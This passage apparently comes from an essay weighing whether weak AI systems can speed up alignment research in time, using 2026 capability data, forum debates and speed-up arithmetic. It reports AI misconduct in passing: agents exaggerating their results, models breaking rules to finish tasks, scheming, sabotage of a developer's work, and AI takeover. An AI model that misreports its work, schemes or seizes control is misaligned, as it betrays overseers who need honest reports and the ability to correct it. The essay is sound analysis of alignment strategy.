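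In this plan, people could also keep weaker systems under control and use their work to put far more effort into aligning the systems that will take over. Greenblatt thus agrees with Yudkowsky that the most important helpers would be dangerous if misaligned, but disagrees about how hard it would be to align them.

He also asked why Rogero assumed that the helpers would have misaligned goals. Rogero replied that the plan itself implied this, because anyone who could already make a powerful AI with the right goals would not need it to solve alignment. But there may be more than one alignment problem. Aligning a system slightly better than human experts may be very different from aligning one far beyond them, and solving the easier problem could help with the harder one.

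Whether a weak system is easier to align than a superintelligence depends on what "aligned" means. Rogero has in mind a system that steers entirely towards human values and would still do so after thinking hard about them. He suspects that anyone who understood minds well enough to build a weak system like that would understand most of what is needed to align a superintelligence.

Greenblatt requires less of the system. It must not scheme, and it must really try to do what people intend, even on open-ended tasks they cannot easily check. Both must remain true as it learns more about itself and its situation. He says this last requirement is probably hard to meet, but he thinks there is a reasonable chance that systems at this level will not scheme even without special effort to prevent it.

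Greenblatt's standard seems right for his purpose. A human safety researcher can do honest work without perfect values, and so could an AI. But the comparison is limited because no single human researcher will ever be in a position to take over the world. Rogero thinks partial alignment makes a very capable system almost no safer until the problem is nearly solved.

### How both views fit the 2026 record

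Rogero also said that AI systems could not make meaningful progress on alignment without being catastrophically dangerous. Taken at face value, this looks wrong, because Sonnet 5 could not complete one browser attack but made a slightly stronger model behave considerably better. Rogero could reply that training away known faults is not progress on the problem he means. But unless he then said what smaller achievement would count, no weak system could prove him wrong.

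AI systems have shown little sign so far of declining to help because they have discovered that their goals differ from ours. Opus 4.6 refused to assist with safety research less often than earlier models had. Anthropic found that when recent Claude models broke rules, they were usually trying to finish their assigned task. This is only modest evidence against Rogero's view, because these models are weaker than the ones he described, and a model quietly doing bad research might leave no trace.

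He has been more clearly right that developers would not stop in a safe range. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks leading models could reliably complete, measured by how long an expert would take, was doubling every 4.7 months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes newer models that have outpaced this trend. If a model can complete tasks only a quarter as long as a dangerous model can, then at the 4.7-month rate it would have a dangerous successor in a little over nine months. Opus 4.6 came out in February, and by April Mythos Preview could finish the simulated network attack that Opus 4.6 could not.

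Anthropic is also building AI models that are stronger researchers. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) gives scores from a test of how well a model can substitute for the company's research staff. The unreleased Model 2 scored 62.8 percent, and Mythos Preview scored 54.8 percent. A developer could keep using an older, weaker model for alignment research, but it would get less capable help.

The record better supports Greenblatt's hope that people can align systems near the level of human experts. Mythos Preview was more capable and better behaved than its predecessors, and Opus 4.8 improved on Opus 4.7 in both respects. Developers can evidently reduce bad behaviour they know how to measure, even as models become more capable.

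However, Greenblatt's standard also covers work that people cannot easily check, and the evidence about that work is much less encouraging. The agents that Owen and Bye tested exaggerated their results even on a scored task, where people could detect the exaggeration. An AI system that takes over safety research would have to report honestly on questions where people could not check its answers.

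## Whether the help is enough and comes in time

Even if weak AI systems do honest work that people can check, their help could leave the hardest part of alignment unsolved or come after the first dangerous system. A complete solution would also do little good if other developers ignored it. Because of those developers, Yudkowsky argues in items 5 and 6 of his list that a pivotal act is necessary.

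### How much of the problem is left

How much help is enough depends on how much work remains, and alignment researchers disagree widely about that. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* describes two who became much more hopeful around the start of 2026. Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit a job in AI safety because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, even if alignment research makes no further progress.

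Garriga-Alonso rejects Yudkowsky's premise that there is only one try at alignment. He thinks developers can fail many times and learn from it, because no new model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage. His reasons are that models cost too much to train and improve too slowly during training for such a jump, and that progress has so far followed a smooth trend. If he is right, modest help may be enough, since each generation of models would need only slightly better methods than the last. But danger may not rise as smoothly as ability does. A model only slightly better at deception than its predecessor could be the first to pass every test its developer has.

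According to Transformer, Leike, Hubinger and Greenblatt all think the superhuman case is still open. Leike said researchers are doing alignment "on easy mode" because today's models aren't really superhuman. Greenblatt has found that the basic methods for overseeing AI work better than he expected, but he thinks a lot will break once models are far more capable than people. Hubinger is positive about current models but remains very worried about later ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he compares what Claude 3 Opus and a typical human would want after long reflection, and says it is close but he would probably pick Claude.

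Irving, who disagreed strongly with Yudkowsky in their debate, takes a similar position. In a podcast interview that Reed (2026) summarises, he says that AI companies' alignment plans might work, but that there is no compelling evidence they will keep working as AI goes from human-level to superhuman. He thinks full superintelligence could arrive within two to three years. None of these four shares Yudkowsky's pessimism, but they all still regard the part he worries about as untested.

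### What developers can train models to do

Whether weak systems could help with that part depends on whether developers can make a model good at alignment research without making it dangerous. In 2026, people argued about this on the online forum LessWrong, under a post that went through Yudkowsky's list item by item. The poster, lc, concluded that four years of progress had supported Christiano's predictions more than Yudkowsky's.

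lc disputed item 8, which says that nobody can keep an AI's useful skills separate from its dangerous ones. lc wrote that companies spend billions of dollars on training environments for particular skills, and that a model gets better at those skills much faster than at everything else. A company could therefore train a model to spot reward hacking, review transcripts or predict another model's behaviour. A program can grade these tasks, and none of them teaches a model to take over the world. But lc granted that companies may not have the right incentives to do this.

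Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that the evidence so far supports the opposite conclusion. Models are good at software engineering because it makes money and is easy to grade, and this skill also does the most to speed up work on more capable AI. They are much worse at conceptual research, which he thinks matters most for alignment. He believes specialised training can push one skill only slightly ahead of the others, so a company that wants a much better alignment researcher has to build a model that is better at everything. If he is right, models will become useful for alignment research only as they stop being weak.

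lc asked why companies don't simply train on mathematics, which is cheap to grade, and let the gains spread to law and programming. Habryka answered that a model trained so narrowly would stop improving even at mathematics. Another participant leaned towards lc, noting how little the training behind OpenAI's first reasoning models had seemed to carry over to other skills. But the same participant said that companies train hard for programming and find it unusually easy to train for, and doubted that either is true of the research Habryka has in mind. So lc may be right about narrow training and still have shown only that it works for the parts of safety research that somebody can grade.

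A different commenter disputed Habryka's claim that models are bad at work that helps safety in particular. This commenter knew of stronger published results from automated safety research than from automated capabilities research, and cited the April weak-to-strong experiment and work in which agents discovered new methods of attacking language models. The commenter said that many safety experiments need little computing power, so agents can make far more attempts for the same money. Someone objected that neither example is central to aligning superintelligence. The commenter answered that such work could lead to harder tasks, for instance by automating the review of research.

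The point about computing power is a good one, but published results are a poor basis for comparison because companies publish safety research and keep much of their capabilities research secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives an idea of how much outsiders miss. Anthropic gave METR unusual access to judge how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. It then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster.

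### Why a shared speed-up may change nothing

Anthropic presents automation as a way to let safety research keep pace as AI begins to build itself. Keeping pace is not enough if alignment starts out behind, as in the earlier example where it would take ten years without AI's help and dangerous AI would take five. If each year of unaided work counts as one unit, the amount of alignment work finished when dangerous AI arrives is

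5 × (speed-up of alignment / speed-up of capabilities)

up to the full 10 units.

| Speed-up of capabilities | Speed-up of alignment | Dangerous AI arrives after | Alignment work done by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 5 years | 5 of 10 units |
| 4 times | 4 times | 15 months | 5 of 10 units |
| 10 times | 2 times | 6 months | 1 of 10 units |
| 4 times | 8 times | 15 months | All 10 units, just in time |
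| 2 times | 5 times | 2.5 years | All 10 units, with 6 months to spare |

If AI speeds up alignment and capabilities research equally, alignment remains as far behind as before, so AI agents could do impressive alignment research without making the world any safer.

A shared speed-up does help if developers are willing to pause before building dangerous systems. If alignment would need five years to catch up without AI, a fourfold speed-up would cut the wait to 15 months. A company or a government might agree to 15 months when it would never agree to five years. But the AI agents that already exist at that point would have to be able to do the remaining work.

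If Habryka's worry about conceptual research is right, alignment would take longer. Suppose AI makes eight of the ten units of alignment work eight times faster but doesn't speed up the other two, which people have to think through themselves. The eight units take one year and the two take two years, so if the work has to happen in sequence, alignment takes three years instead of 15 months. Even if agents did the eight units instantly, alignment would take two years.

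Which field speeds up first also matters. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that most areas of capabilities research will become ten times faster before safety research does. It argues that capabilities research has clearer feedback and depends more on engineering than on new insights. In one of its scenarios, capabilities research speeds up tenfold in 2030, but alignment research doesn't speed up greatly until 2032. With the numbers above, dangerous AI would arrive after six months, when alignment researchers had finished half a unit of work out of ten.

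In the post's other scenario, progress on capabilities depends mostly on enormous computing power, so extra AI labour adds little to it, while safety researchers solve key problems within a year. This applies the commenter's point about cheap experiments on a larger scale. The forecast deserves little weight, since its author spent about a week on it and asks readers to take it lightly. But the two reasons behind it fit the experiments of 2026, in which agents did well when they had a score to raise and badly when they had to decide what would count as an answer.

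### How much faster researchers have become

Measurements of the speed-up are rough, and few separate alignment from other research. The 16 Anthropic employees who assessed Opus 4.6 estimated that it roughly doubled their productivity. Leike's informal poll of alignment managers suggests a smaller gain. If a manager would give up 10 to 25 percent of a team to keep its AI tools, the tools are worth about as much as those people, which implies a speed-up of between 1.1 and 1.3 times (1 / 0.9 and 1 / 0.75). The managers answered slightly earlier than the employees and may value people for more than this year's output, but they were considering a team's results rather than their own working day.

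Estimates based on the amount of code come out higher. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time on code and now produce eight times as much of it. If each new line is worth as much as an old one, a common economic formula gives an overall speed-up of

8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

People tend to use AI most freely for the code that matters least, and coding is often not the bottleneck in alignment projects.

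*I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI* describes how one safety researcher's work became harder to speed up. At first, the researcher tried small variations on toy models, with training runs of under an hour and fairly concrete measures of success, and better tools could have sped this up a great deal. When the project moved to real models, runs took more than three hours, the results were harder to interpret, and the researcher had to think longer about which variations to try. The researcher expected 6 to 12 months of progress in tools to make the work only 1.5 to 2 times faster than a year before. Alignment research probably tends to slow down in this way as it gets closer to the systems that matter.

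Figures for AI research as a whole are no more precise. In September 2026 Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5.1 remained well below the company's human researchers and engineers, and that its effect on the pace of research was in line with existing trends. METR (2026) then examined Mythos 5.2 before its November release and found that it improved substantially on Fable 5.1, the public version of Mythos 5.1, on tasks whose results are easy to verify. METR was uncertain but thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research.

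In *Paul Christiano*, a podcast interview from the same month, Patel (2026) sums up METR's findings by saying that AI progress has doubled. If capabilities research now moves twice as fast, alignment research in the example above would have to move four times as fast, a larger speedup than any estimated for safety researchers.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2025 that the company aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. These goals are for AI research in general. A system that met them could speed up alignment research, but it would speed up capabilities research at least as much unless OpenAI chose otherwise.

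### Whether companies would spend AI labour on safety

A company can change the ratio by deciding what its AI agents work on. Suppose it gives 5 percent of its research labour, human and artificial, to alignment. If agents multiply that labour by ten and the share stays the same, both fields speed up tenfold and alignment is as far behind as before. Raising the share to 10 percent would slightly more than double alignment's speed relative to capabilities, from 5/95 to 10/90, which is just enough in the example. If extra labour really did turn into progress at a steady rate, this small shift would avoid a catastrophe.

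Companies have not been eager to make such choices. Most of their human researchers work on making models more capable, and OpenAI's superalignment team never received the computing power it was promised. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* points out that safety teams will need the most internal support just when everyone else at the company wants computing power too. It recommends building that support early and handing each task to the first AI system that can do it. For example, AI may be able to do much of the work on tests and monitoring before it can help identify which dangers to test for. A company that waits will train its next model with worse safety methods than it could have had.

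The amount of effort may matter more than the difficulty of the problem. According to Transformer, Greenblatt has written that risk seems "very elastic to how much people try", and that political will for international coordination, together with serious investment in safety, could reduce the risk from misaligned AI to 7 percent. Stuart Russell, a professor of AI, also thinks safe AI is possible but does not expect companies to build it without regulation. On either view, more capable research agents would not be enough if companies used them for work other than safety.

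### Whether other developers would use the method

If one company's agents did find a good method, its competitors would need to adopt it too. Christiano helped invent an earlier method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns to give answers that people rate highly. Developers all over the world adopted it because it made chatbots more useful. Companies will probably adopt another alignment method quickly if it also improves the product.

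Companies may be slower to adopt an alignment method that makes the product worse. All ten winning methods in the August experiment lowered the model's score for following instructions. Drops of that size might be tolerable in a model that would otherwise be dangerous, but a company that doubted the danger would have little reason to accept them.

Open-weight models are harder still, because anyone can download them and train the alignment out. The best ones are only months behind the leading closed models. In item 4, Yudkowsky gave the leading developer a two-year head start over five rivals. If today's gap persists, a careful company will have less than two years to finish a method and persuade everyone else to use it.

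On the other hand, there may be fewer developers to persuade than Yudkowsky expected. The cost of training a leading model has risen steeply since 2022, and the chips come from a complicated supply chain. lc argues that governments could therefore prevent dangerous models for more than two years if they were serious. Chips and methods keep improving, so this would only delay the problem, as Yudkowsky said of any such restraint.

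Christiano's reply in 2022 was that many modest contributions could lower the risk without any pivotal act. How well this works depends on how risky AI was to begin with. Suppose three developers each have a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of one another. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49 percent.

If one developer halves its own risk, the total falls only to 42 percent. If it shares the method and all three halve their risk, the total falls to 27 percent, even though no one has been stopped from building anything.

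Now suppose that each developer starts with a 99 percent chance of catastrophe, which is closer to Yudkowsky's view. A shared method that cuts this to 90 percent makes each developer ten times as likely to succeed, but the total risk is still 99.9 percent. Modest gains can greatly reduce the total risk if alignment is moderately hard, but they barely reduce it if failure is nearly certain. This probably explains much of why Christiano sees no need for a pivotal act and Yudkowsky insists on one.

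AI systems could also help by producing evidence that persuades governments to act. For example, an auditing agent might catch a model sabotaging its developer's work, and legislators could read its findings. If such evidence led to an international halt, it would achieve what Yudkowsky wanted from a pivotal act without an AI strong enough to burn GPUs. He could answer that producing this evidence doesn't meet his definition of a pivotal weak act because people can already gather it themselves, but the halt would still have happened.

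### Christiano's warning in November 2026

Christiano, who made the main case in 2022 that AI could help in time, now heads the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and has joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he opened a series of lectures in Toronto by warning that AI systems may well take over within three years. He called this "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He hopes that governments will slow development, but he thinks the risk would remain exceptionally high even then.

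A week later, on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover within a year nearer to 10 percent than to 1 percent, and the chance of superintelligence within a year at perhaps one in three unless the industry slows. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, he was speaking as a private citizen. His reasons included the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month. In the passages Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, he says his main short-term worry is that AI is automating AI development, which rapidly increases the amount and quality of the labour behind it.

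Christiano already accepted in 2022 that AI help might not make the problem go away, and he still counts on that help, so this is not quite a change of sides. By Patel's summary, he thinks that fixing reward hacks and building better graders will work for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. Several approaches together might do better than any one of them, provided they don't all fail for the same reason. The hope is that AI systems will find the solution during the intelligence explosion, the period when AI rapidly improves AI. But systems in the middle of an intelligence explosion would not be weak. If they supplied the decisive help, they would have to be aligned or under control already, which is much closer to Yudkowsky's 2022 claim than to a refutation of it.

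Christiano also thinks poor security could leave companies unable to stop at the brink. If a company slowed down for safety, somebody could steal its models or methods and race ahead. He said "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to copy most of their work on algorithms. He therefore wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms now, until they can protect them. He expects that to take at least months, possibly 6 to 12.

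In the example with a fourfold speed-up, a one-year pause in capabilities progress would let alignment researchers finish four of their five missing units. Christiano's proposal would not stop capabilities progress entirely, since companies could still train larger models with existing algorithms. He admits that few people share his view, though he told Patel that a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on it.
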